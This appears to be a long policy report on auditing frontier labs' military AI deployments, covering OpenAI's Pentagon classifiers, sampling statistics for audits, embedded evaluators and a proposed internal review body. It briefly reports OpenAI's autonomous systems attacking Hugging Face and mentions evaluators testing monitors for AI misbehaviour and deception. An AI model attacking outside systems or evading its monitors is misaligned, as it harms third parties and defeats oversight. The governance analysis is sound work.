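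After the August article, Microsoft brought in the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy for a second review. They examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but did not open the unit's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records still supported parts of the Guardian's account, showing how much storage the defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

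On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The review was still under way. He wrote that the Guardian had relied partly on sources outside Microsoft who had information the company could not access.

Microsoft took seven weeks to act once it had specific evidence. Finding the breach had taken leaked documents and 11 sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The penalty was limited because Microsoft kept other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

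Labs have better access to content than a company that rents out storage, because their filters must process every request. But labs already agree to keep no record of some business customers' requests, and a military customer can ask for the same.

Billing records may be the part of the Microsoft case most applicable to classified networks. A lab that charges by volume learns how much a customer uses even if it cannot read any of the content. A sudden tenfold rise at one intelligence command would be a reason to ask questions, though it would not prove a breach. The lab could not rely on the press to report how the system was being used, because people who leaked details of a classified American system would risk prosecution.

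### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs and updates the classifiers itself. The check is therefore independent of the Pentagon but not of OpenAI, which would be monitoring its own customer. OpenAI's description of the agreement names no outside auditor.

One of OpenAI's safeguards is to deploy only by cloud, never on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on board. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep working after losing radio contact, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could take instructions from a distant server. Cloud-only deployment also doesn't stop software in a command centre from proposing targets faster than officers can properly check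 them.

OpenAI does not say whose cloud it uses. Because the work is classified, the company depends on its cleared staff to verify anything. These include engineers who help the government use the models, and safety researchers whom OpenAI describes as "in the loop". The company does not say how many there are, or whether any of them can stop a request. The engineers are also supposed to notice when the military users they help break the rules, and these two roles can conflict.

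The number of breaches found depends heavily on how many cleared staff can check flagged requests. Suppose, for illustration, that military users send a million requests a month, and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier flags 90 of those, along with 1 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. One person can check 100 flagged requests a day, or 2,000 a month. Five people could check almost all the flagged requests and would find nearly all of the 90 breaches. Two people could check about 40 per cent and would find around 36 breaches.

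Even a careful reviewer could miss a breach, because the wording of a request does not always reveal one. A search for everyone who met a particular person in Houston might have a court order behind it or no legal basis, and the reviewer would need the legal paperwork to know which.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

No published clause settles whether OpenAI's control of its filters or the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses takes priority, but the published text favours the Pentagon. The Pentagon's right appears in a contract clause that OpenAI released, while OpenAI's control of its filters appears only in the company's commentary. The same clause requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its filters are such protocols. But the clause also mentions "operational requirements", which the Pentagon could cite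 to have a filter removed.

If the contract includes the limits on vendor modifications that President Trump called for in June 2026, a filter that was already running when the Pentagon accepted the system may be easier to defend than one OpenAI added after noticing a worrying search.

Whoever operates the filter has an advantage in a dispute over a blocked request. If that is OpenAI, the request stays blocked until the company changes something, and the Pentagon has to complain, threaten to leave or claim a breach of contract. This gives OpenAI power for as long as it is willing to use it. But Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, so the Pentagon can point to a more obliging supplier. OpenAI says it is unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but it does not say which safeguards are key, and it could loosen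 the others without telling anyone outside the company.

The Pentagon also has a legitimate complaint about filters that block requests instead of flagging them. In the invented example, such a filter would stop about 10,000 harmless requests a month, and one of those might concern an imminent attack. Hospitals have a similar problem with confidential records, and many let a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency by giving a reason, which the system records for later review. A military filter could likewise let an officer proceed with an ambiguous search after naming the legal authority for it. The Pentagon would get its answer in time, and an auditor would have a list of the cases most worth checking.

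OpenAI expects to discuss privacy and security problems with other labs and cloud providers in a Pentagon working group. That group might agree on such a procedure, but its members are the Pentagon and its suppliers, so someone outside the group would need to check whether they followed it.

### What an independent auditor would need

Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can currently tell whether the safeguards in their deal are "functioning or merely stated", as Ryan (2026) put it in *When the Guardrails Come Off* shortly after the signing. Ryan wants legislators to create technical review bodies with security clearance and the authority to test the safeguards. He also wants labs with government contracts to publish which protections they have included and which they have waived. A review body inside the company could do part of this work, but the Pentagon would have little reason to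 open its records to a vendor's employees.

An auditor would need a security clearance before starting work, and the government, which the auditor would be checking, grants clearances. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have rarely reviewed the reasons for refusing one. The process can also be slow. Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance. Choosing auditors who already have clearances, such as retired military lawyers and scientists at national laboratories, would be quicker. The Pentagon would also find it awkward to reject someone it had previously trusted with secrets.

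An auditor would need both the logs, which show what users asked, and the legal memoranda, which show why the Pentagon's lawyers thought a type of use was lawful. With only the memoranda, the auditor could not tell whether users stayed within the lawyers' limits.

The auditor should also choose which requests to examine, and a random sample is not enough. If one request in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one breach. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Because random sampling is likely to miss such rare breaches, the auditor would also need to examine flagged requests, emergency overrides and unusual surges in use.

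Neither the lab nor the Pentagon should be able to end the audit alone, or to cut the auditor's budget, staff or formal powers alone. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that any cut takes effect only after Congress has been notified.

Independent audits are difficult to fund because each obvious source of money has an interest in the result. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Government funding makes sense for an audit of a company's safety tests, but in an audit of military use the Pentagon would be paying for an investigation of itself. Congress could provide a separate budget, or every lab with a military contract could pay into a common fund that none of them controlled.

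The auditor must also be able to publish some findings. Before the audit begins, the parties could agree on what to report, such as the number of requests examined, the number of breaches and the number of times someone refused access. A statement like "We examined 3,000 requests, found four breaches and could not inspect two systems" does not reveal any military secrets.

American surveillance law offers a precedent for auditing the logs of a secret system and publishing meaningful numbers. The Justice Department reviews the FBI's searches of a classified database of intercepted communications and reports violations to a special court. In May 2023 the government released a redacted opinion by that court describing more than 278,000 improper searches. The government also publishes yearly counts of the FBI's searches for information about Americans. The reviewers worked for the executive branch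 but had to report to judges, and no lab's military contract is known to require reporting of that kind.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs began giving outside evaluators much more access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. The immediate cause, which was unrelated to military contracts, was that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

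In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto its conclusions.

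This was a considerable improvement on the previous terms, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only Anthropic's own risk report, and the company could have blocked their review completely, although it did not remove anything.

Redaction can still hide a lot. In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could tell readers about the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A military auditor would need the same right even more, because the government would have stronger grounds for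 removing evidence and readers would have fewer other sources.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote that its own access was not comparable to that. Its terms are unusually clear because it published them in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

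- Its staff have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access.
- OpenAI provides computing power and office space but pays no fee.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if they affected its conclusions.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

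Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). These evaluators can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

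Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

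The approved list would seriously weaken a military audit. An engineer who had seen a forbidden search could approach the auditor only with the company's knowledge, and the company might not want to upset its customer.

The evaluators also differ in independence. In September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the lab, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce's refusal of a fee fits these conditions. Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with them because it and Anthropic set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to corporate clients. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards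 yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

None of these programmes, as the companies have described them, covers military use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their subject as the risks involved in building the company's models. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which excludes customers' use of them.

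Even with a wider remit, an evaluator with only an employee's access to Anthropic's systems could not see the Pentagon's requests, because Anthropic's employees could not see them. At OpenAI, the evaluator would need the same clearance as the staff on the classified deployment, and the Pentagon would have to agree.

Evaluators could still do some useful work without waiting for the Pentagon. They could check whether the model a lab supplies to the military refuses fewer requests than the public version. If the records are not classified, they could also count how often the lab has loosened a filter at the government's request. METR has tested how well OpenAI's monitors detect misbehaviour by OpenAI's AI systems, and a team with security clearances could adapt that kind of test to a military deployment. GenAI.mil would be a sensible place to start because it is not a classified system.

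### Inspectors general and weapons reviews

Government auditors already have the clearances that the labs' evaluators lack. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records, gets its budget from Congress and can investigate classified programmes. The office can also examine military AI, as it did in a January 2022 evaluation of how the Pentagon managed its Project Maven contracts.

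The defence secretary can stop the inspector general from auditing operational plans or intelligence matters if this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, so the secretary cannot block an audit secretly. This is a better safeguard than most of those inside the labs.

The president can also dismiss the Pentagon's inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump removed Robert Storch from that post, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

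Even a secure inspector general might not protect a lab's red lines. The office looks mainly for fraud, waste and violations of law or policy. If a contract allows any lawful use, a lawful search that crosses one of the lab's red lines is not a violation.

In a weapons review, Pentagon lawyers check whether a new weapon is legal before the military acquires it. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the lawyers don't review each later use of a weapon, and the Pentagon rarely publishes the results of its reviews. A general-purpose model that suggests targets to an officer might not count as a weapon.

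The Pentagon can also relax these reviews because its own directives set the procedure. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive them, and *Governance as a "Blocker"* notes that his memo treats testing and evaluation as obstacles. A statute protects the Pentagon's independent operational testing office, which Congress created in 1983, but Hegseth still cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

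The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, may have the most useful existing power. A prototype Other Transaction agreement worth more than $5 million must let the head of the GAO examine the participating companies' records, unless an exception applies or the Pentagon waives the requirement and notifies Congress. The ceilings on the labs' 2025 awards were far above $5 million, so some or all of those awards should include this term.

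The GAO has cleared staff and often publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports. It could ask a lab for its record of filter changes and its correspondence with the Pentagon, although the users' requests might exist only on government systems. There is no public sign that it has used this power on a frontier lab. The GAO could not order the Pentagon or a lab to stop anything, so Congress would have to act on its findings.

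## Designing a review body that cannot be dissolved quietly

Government auditors do not check the military against a lab's own red lines. A lab that wants this check would need a review body, a standing group that checks contracts against written standards and issues findings. The most detailed public design for one is *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*, by Alex Turner, the researcher who tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal. No company has adopted the framework, which adapts the 25-page proposal he sent to Demis Hassabis for any company that sells both AI and cloud services.

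Turner expected Google's cloud business to look for loopholes and the Pentagon to resist any terms at all. He left the final decision on almost everything to the company's leaders, but designed the review body so that they could not easily ignore or close it without their own staff finding out. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says he did not want it weakened as quietly as Google had weakened its 2018 principles. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on his drafts, and he used a language model to help with the legal wording.

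### Human control and untargeted profiling

Turner's standard on force forbids the use of a company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each decision to attack. Google's contract with the Pentagon has a similar phrase but reportedly leaves it undefined. Under Turner's definition, an identifiable, accountable person must form their own judgement about each target, including the risk to civilians, and the system must leave them enough time to do so. An officer who approved a weapon's general instructions in the morning would not meet this standard, nor would one who had to confirm a new target every few seconds.

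The standard also covers non-lethal force, attacks on occupied buildings, and attacks on power and water supplies. It exempts logistics, defences against incoming missiles, and research that involves no live targets.

The other standard forbids "untargeted profiling". Turner distinguishes surveillance, which collects data, from profiling, which uses data to draw conclusions about people. Under his rule, the military could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people unless investigators had already identified them on specific evidence. Data an agency bought from a broker counts as bulk data. A judge must also have approved the scrutiny of any individual who is in the United States, or who is an American citizen or permanent resident abroad.

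In the hypothetical Houston search, all 400 profiles would break this rule, including those of the 50 people who were not citizens. The Pentagon could not defend the search by pointing out that its real target was a foreign agent. People outside the United States get less protection. In a war zone, the military could use the AI to identify people it had never heard of, but it would still have to meet the standard on force before attacking them.

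Neither standard covers ordinary computing or storage. A company could therefore have stored Unit 8200's recordings, as Microsoft did, without violating the Framework, as long as its AI did not analyse them.

### The seven members

The company's chief scientist appoints the review body and receives its findings. At least four of the seven members come from AI research or development. Two come from the teams that serve military or other public-sector customers, and one comes from another discipline, such as ethics or the law of war. Members keep their ordinary jobs but spend at least a fifth of their time on reviews. The body has its own budget and at least four full-time staff, none of whom may also work in defence sales.

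Turner gave the public-sector teams two seats to make the plan easier for the cloud business to accept. The members in those seats must recuse themselves when the body reviews a deal their own team negotiated.

The body's findings are advisory, except that nobody may remove or alter the systems that detect and stop violations, such as usage monitoring and the ability to suspend service, without its approval. Turner made this exception because all other oversight depends on those systems.

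However, the boundary of this power is unclear. The body must approve changes to "classifier systems", but the company can adjust "output filtering" through its normal review process. A classifier that blocks a forbidden search fits both terms, so the company could call it a filter and loosen it without the body's approval.

Under the Framework, anyone who works on a military deployment can also ask whether it complies and must get an answer within ten business days. If the answer shows that leaders have overridden a finding, the company cannot make that person keep working on the deployment. This resembles the right of refusal that DeepMind's union wants, but it applies only after the body has found a violation.

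### One contract from review to yearly report

Suppose the Pentagon wants a lab's model to propose targets to officers at a military command. The contract and the dates are invented, but the intervals and voting thresholds are Turner's.

1. **Review.** On Monday 1 March the body confirms that it has all the documents. It has ten business days, until 15 March. It then issues a written hold, which gives it up to ten more, until 29 March. If it did nothing, the lab could sign.
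2. **Finding.** On 29 March the members find that the contract breaks the standard on force, because each officer would have about 20 seconds to judge a target. They have two business days to tell the chief scientist.
3. **Override.** The chief scientist has another two business days, until 2 April, to overrule the finding or pass it to the chief executive. On 5 April the chief executive decides to go ahead, and has 30 days, until 5 May, to give the body written reasons.
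4. **Reply.** On 12 May the members vote five to two to stand by their finding. Four votes would have been enough to record that they still disagree. Five are enough to send a case about force to a committee of the company's board, which must have the papers by 26 May. A profiling case would need six. The committee can ask for a briefing but does not have to act.
5. **Report.** The body's yearly report to AI staff counts one more override. It also shows that the chief executive made the decision and that the body still disagreed. It does not describe the contract or give anyone's reasons.

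The time limits are less firm than they look. The ten days begin only when the members agree that the paperwork is complete, and they decide what counts as complete, so they could delay a deal by asking for more documents. Turner is also unclear about when the lab may sign. In one passage, the lab must wait until a leader has explained the override in writing, but in another, leaders have 30 days to write the explanation. A chief executive who wanted to sign quickly could satisfy both passages by writing a short explanation the same day.

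Even ten days may be too long for a negotiation like the one in 2026, when Hegseth gave Anthropic from a Tuesday to a Friday.

The voting rules have a more serious flaw. The two public-sector members might both have to step aside from the large military deals that most need attention, leaving only five voters. A profiling case could then never get the six votes it needs to reach the board, and a case about force would need all five. Turner could fix this by requiring a share of participating members' votes, such as three-quarters. He may not have worried much about it, because he included the route to the board as something he could give up in negotiations.

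The yearly report would also have come too late for Google's employees in April. Under the Framework, the body would have examined the Pentagon deal before Google signed, but most staff might have waited months to learn of an override. A member could warn them sooner by resigning, though the body would lose a critic. Members who leave over a finding may tell all AI staff the general nature of the disagreement without asking permission.

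### Findings about secret work

Only two or three of the seven members would have top-secret clearance, because Turner wanted most of the body to stay free of secrecy rules. The cleared members would read the classified documents and write an unclassified summary for the others. In the targeting case, the documents might show that one officer reviews 180 targets an hour. In the summary, the cleared members could write only that officers do not have time to judge each target and that the system therefore fails the standard. All seven members would then vote.

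The other members cannot check that judgement themselves, but if they doubt it, a majority can appoint another cleared person, from inside or outside the company, to write a separate summary. The yearly report also shows how often secrecy prevented a full review and how often someone refused the body access.

Turner argues that these summaries belong to the company because they are its employees' opinions about its own product, not government documents. That is plausible for a bare verdict of "non-compliant", but much more doubtful for the reasons behind it, since under US rules a text that paraphrases classified information is normally classified too. The government and a cleared member could easily disagree about whether "officers do not have time" reveals classified information.

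The member would bear the personal risk in such a dispute, because the government could withdraw their clearance or even prosecute them. Turner proposes that the company pay for an outside lawyer, and that the member's duty to report be suspended if that lawyer confirms a credible legal danger. As a result, cautious members may write summaries that tell their colleagues very little.

The Framework also forbids the company to cite secrecy to hide a contract's existence from the body. But the government sometimes classifies the existence of a programme, and company policy cannot override that, so the lab would have to turn down such work or break its own rule.

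### What leaders must do to close the body

Leaders may change the body's powers or abolish it, but they must first give all AI staff 30 days' written notice and a reason. The body keeps working during that time. If it has unresolved findings against the company, the notice must disclose them and how leaders responded. A company that had often ignored the body would therefore have more to disclose when closing it.

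As the history of earlier boards shows, leaders can disable a body without abolishing it. Turner requires the same 30 days' notice for indirect cuts:

- a reorganisation that moves AI work out of the body's reach
- a budget below the original level, after inflation
- a seat that stays empty for more than 30 days
- the transfer of more than one cleared member within a year without a timely replacement
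- any new restriction on the body's access
- any pattern of actions that in practice stops the body from doing its job

He also removed much of the advantage of leaving seats empty. If the body has fewer than four members, the lab cannot sign any contract that needs advance review until it fills the vacancies. At the US privacy oversight board, by contrast, vacancies stopped new investigations while the surveillance continued.

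If members think that leaders have undermined them, they can declare this by majority vote. The chief scientist then has 15 days to fix the problem, and only the members can decide whether it is fixed. If it is not, the members must tell all AI staff within 24 hours.

These rules are the best part of the design, but two details weaken them. Turner does not define an "unresolved" finding, so leaders could argue that an override resolves one, leaving them little to disclose. The findings are also legally privileged, and only the company's general counsel can waive that privilege. Leaders who wanted to close the review body quietly could ask the general counsel to object to the disclosure meant to deter them.

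No one outside the company has a clear right to enforce the notice period either. If leaders locked the body out without notice, its members could tell their colleagues but might have no claim in court. Writing some of these rights into employment contracts would make them harder to withdraw.

### Replacing the members

A leader who controls the appointments may not need to close the body. The chief scientist can remove any member during their term and has to explain the decision only to the other members. If a friendlier replacement fills the seat within 30 days, the vacancy is too short to require notice to staff. The rule about patterns of action should cover a purge, but the members decide by majority whether a pattern exists, and by then most of them may be replacements.

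Turner wrote that his design's one assumption about trust is that the chief scientist will be reasonable for long enough to appoint the body. This is too optimistic because the chief scientist also has the power of removal, and so has to remain reasonable for as long as they hold the job.

Staggered terms should at least slow a takeover, but under Turner's term lengths most seats would soon come up together. Two of the first members serve one year, two serve two years and three serve three, and everyone after that serves two years. The one-year seats therefore come up again after three years, just as the three-year terms end. From then on, the chief scientist would fill five of the seven seats together every two years. If all later members served three-year terms instead, no more than three seats would come up in any year.

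The company could also let the chief scientist remove members only for misconduct or incapacity, and require an explanation to all AI staff for any removal. This would make it harder to remove someone who was merely bad at the job, but the company would have to wait at most a few years to replace them.

### Jeff Dean's departure under the succession clause

Turner hoped that Jeff Dean would lead the body at Google, so Dean's departure in August 2026 is a good test of the Framework's succession rule. Under the Framework, the chief scientist names one member as chair. If the chief scientist leaves, or the company restructures or abolishes the post, the chair takes over the chief scientist's powers, including appointing members and ruling on findings. If Google had adopted the Framework in the spring and Dean had left on the day his departure was announced, AI staff would have heard about the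 handover by 12 August.

Google might have argued that there was nothing to hand over because the chief scientist job was never vacant. *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away* (Montti, 2026) describes Hassabis as Dean's replacement in that job. However, Hassabis's new post is at Alphabet, while Dean's was at Google. Read literally, the clause also gives Dean's powers to the chair and has no rule for passing them to a new chief scientist.

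The answer would matter because, on Google's reading, Hassabis would choose the members, and he co-wrote the announcement that dropped Google's weapons pledge. Turner could prevent the dispute by letting the chair keep the powers until a majority of the body accepts a new chief scientist.

The review body might also have lost its chair. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left with Dean to found his new company. A chief scientist is likely to appoint trusted colleagues, who may be the people most likely to leave with him. If the chair left, the remaining members would elect a new one.

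If the handover had gone smoothly, the body would have gained formal power. The chair could have refused to override findings, leaving only the chief executive able to do so, and would also have chosen new members. But the chair would not have had Dean's standing. Pichai would probably have found it easier to overrule a less famous researcher, or to close the body with 30 days' notice once it no longer answered to any executive.

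### How much pressure a finding would create

Like a petition, Turner's review body relies on the company's fear that some employees will leave. In the hypothetical signing decision, a company under threat of government retaliation would have backed down if it expected 60 departures. If 6,000 AI staff read the yearly report, the company would have to expect one in 100 of them to leave, compared with one in ten of the 600 people who signed a letter. But most of the 6,000 would have shown no interest in the subject, and the report would give them only a number.

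Publishing the report would put more pressure on the company, because customers and journalists could also react. A report sent to thousands of people may leak anyway. Turner kept it internal and included no confidential details, which makes it easier for a company to accept but less useful to anyone who wants to know what happened.

Turner also offers executives a legal reason to want a review body. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, a jury awarded $42 million against a contractor over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2026. He suggests that a company with a record of careful reviews could better defend itself against a negligence claim, though he acknowledges that no court has held an AI company liable on a similar theory. A record can also hurt the company. If the military used a model to kill civilians after the chief executive had overridden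 a warning, the victims' lawyers would seek that warning as evidence.

This is why a company lawyer sits in on every discussion without a vote. Turner believes the lawyer's presence makes the body's papers privileged, so that opponents could not obtain them but the company could choose to show them to a court. He is probably overconfident on both points. A lawyer's presence is not enough, because American courts also ask whether people were communicating to get legal advice, and an ethics review has other purposes. A company that discloses the favourable papers may also have to hand over unfavourable ones on the same subject. Executives who understood this might prefer that the body not write down its findings.

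The biggest practical obstacle is the Pentagon. The Framework allows work that involves targeting or profiling only where the lab can still monitor its model and suspend service within 72 hours. It also requires the Pentagon to show its legal reasoning and accept a neutral auditor. President Trump's June 2026 order against vendors disabling their systems goes against the suspension condition.

A lab would need these rights in the contract itself. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* quotes Tillipman's warning that a contractor usually cannot end a government contract just because the government broke it. A lab that ended one anyway and lost in court could owe heavy damages. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that government contracts often forbid companies to retain data, and concludes that companies are badly placed to police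 government use. The Framework's monitoring could not work under a contract that forbids retaining data.

If the Pentagon insisted on its usual terms, nearly every general-purpose classified contract would fail the standards. Leaders would have to either stop signing such contracts or override the body each time. After a few years of routine overrides, staff would learn little more from the yearly count than how many classified contracts the company had. The body could keep its findings informative by grading them, so that a contract with no monitoring received a worse grade than one with a weak auditor.

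### Comments from readers and Turner's replies

Commenters on Turner's essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* disagreed about whether he had attempted governance. One called his failure a reason for pessimism about governance. Another objected that his effort was only a petition, and that people should put more effort into enforceable laws. A third replied that the petition asked for policies that would have enforced the company's own principles and added that common law gives a state no way to sue someone for changing their mind.

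The second reader is right about what happened, since Google never adopted the rules and so never tested them. The third is right that the proposal contained more than a plea, but exaggerates how freely companies can break promises. American consumer regulators have acted against companies for breaking published privacy promises. Stopping a company from openly withdrawing a promise for the future is much harder, and Turner's notice period is meant to narrow that gap.

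Another reader suggested that a company could sign whatever the government demanded and then quietly fail to deliver. Someone, apparently Turner, replied that this can be a smart strategy but saw nobody in Google's chain of command who would pursue it, and added that Google had agreed to adapt its safeguards to the military's needs. Deliberate underperformance would also confirm the Pentagon's fear of secret tampering, while an open refusal by a review body would not.

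To Hassabis's objection that boards fail under pressure, Turner replies that his body would add friction to bad deals without preventing them.

In July 2026 Hassabis himself called for a different kind of body, a US standards body to test frontier models, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the testers found a dangerous model. Turner's body has a similar weakness, because it can establish that a contract is unacceptable, but the people who wanted the contract then decide what to do.

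### Turning advice into a veto

Several changes would give the body more than advice. Each would cost the company something that Turner tried to spare it.

| Change | What it would achieve | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lab cannot sign if five members object | A real veto | A few employees could expose the whole company to government sanctions |
| Only the full board of directors can override, and staff learn of it before signing | Leaders face staff while the terms are still open | Slower deals, and leaks during negotiations |
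| The chief scientist can remove members only for misconduct or incapacity | Leaders cannot pack the body to avoid a veto | Poor members stay until their terms end |
| The body must approve any change to filters as well as monitoring | The Pentagon cannot have safeguards loosened on request | Delays to harmless fixes, and a reason for the Pentagon to choose another vendor |

Anthropic's case best illustrates the drawbacks of a full veto. Its refusal put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, and the chief executive who made that choice answered to a board. Under a veto, five researchers and ethicists could make the same choice for a company the size of Google. The Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives would apply more strongly to them. They might also become less candid, because it is easier to write "this contract breaks our standards" when doing so does not automatically cancel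 the contract. Company leaders would have a strong reason to appoint people who would never object.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national AI programme, recommends a board of technical experts to which Congress would give the legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Such a board could claim a public mandate, which a company's own employees cannot. But creating it would require a statute, and the proposal concerns the development of AI more than its sale to the military.

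A temporary veto might suit a company better. If five members objected, the lab would wait 30 days before signing, and AI staff would learn immediately that the body had found a violation. The chief executive could still sign after the 30 days, but staff would have a month's notice, which Google's employees lacked in April. The Pentagon might choose another supplier in the meantime, so a company would have to care enough about its standards to accept that risk.

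A permanent veto would also require a different rule on dissolution. Under the current Framework, leaders whose contract was vetoed could give 30 days' notice, close the body and then sign the contract. To prevent that, someone other than the company's leaders would have to agree before the body could close.

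## Charters, courts and legislation as outside limits

A frontier lab's leaders cannot quietly remove a limit that someone else controls, whether that is a trust that elects directors, a state attorney general, the shareholders, a court or Congress. Each has some power over the company or the Pentagon, but that power often does not extend to a military contract.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

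Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect and remove directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until it covers a majority of the board.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. OpenAI promised them that the foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that a safety and security committee of the foundation's board could halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

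| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's safety and security committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main power** | Elects and removes directors | Appoints and removes directors | Can order safeguards or halt a release |
| **Can it block a military contract?** | Only by replacing directors | Only by replacing directors | Only if the contract raises a safety or security issue about a model |
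| **Who can enforce the arrangement?** | Anthropic, and shareholders with a large enough stake held for long enough | The foundation and the attorneys general | The foundation and the attorneys general |
| **Who can change it?** | Among others, a large supermajority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent | OpenAI, after warning the attorneys general of significant changes | OpenAI, after warning the attorneys general of significant changes |

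Anthropic's trustees could elect directors who would dismiss a chief executive for signing a bad contract, but they could hardly do so in the three days that Hegseth gave the company in February. OpenAI's committee could act faster because it does not have to replace anyone. But its power over releases is poorly suited to military sales, because OpenAI releases nothing new if the Pentagon uses the same model as everyone else.

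The committee would have a better argument if OpenAI adapted a version of its models for the military, as the phrase "OpenAI Mission Models" in its contract papers suggests. Loosening a filter for military users looks like a safety decision, and if it is, the directors would have to ignore the Pentagon's money when making it. Nobody has publicly tested either argument, and there is no public sign that the committee reviewed the February agreement. The foundation and the company also had nearly the same directors, including Sam Altman, when OpenAI restructured.

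OpenAI's promises are harder to abandon than Google's AI principles were, because the attorneys general could take OpenAI to court. But they would first have to learn of a breach, and a state official has no right to read a classified contract.

A charter without an outside supervisor can change with little notice. Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation and gave up that status by May 2024. The change was in public records but attracted no attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

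### What a share listing would change

Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, warns that keeping a costly red line is "precisely the kind of choice that fiduciary duty disfavors" once a company answers to public shareholders.

Delaware law gives Anthropic's board wide discretion over military contracts. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people it affects. Courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably strike. The board could therefore defend either refusing a military contract or signing one.

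A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balanced profit against the mission. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, they need 2 per cent of the shares to bring such a suit, which would be $20 billion of stock at Anthropic's valuation. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. Investors could sue over neglect of either profit or the mission, but would probably lose in both cases.

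A stock listing may pose a greater risk to the trust than to the directors. The early investors accepted the trust, but they would then share voting power with funds that bought the stock for its returns, and a large enough majority could weaken the trust. The likelihood depends on how many votes the new shares carry. But a listed company must normally disclose a charter amendment within four business days, so a change like xAI's could not go unnoticed for a year at Anthropic.

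### Alphabet's shareholders

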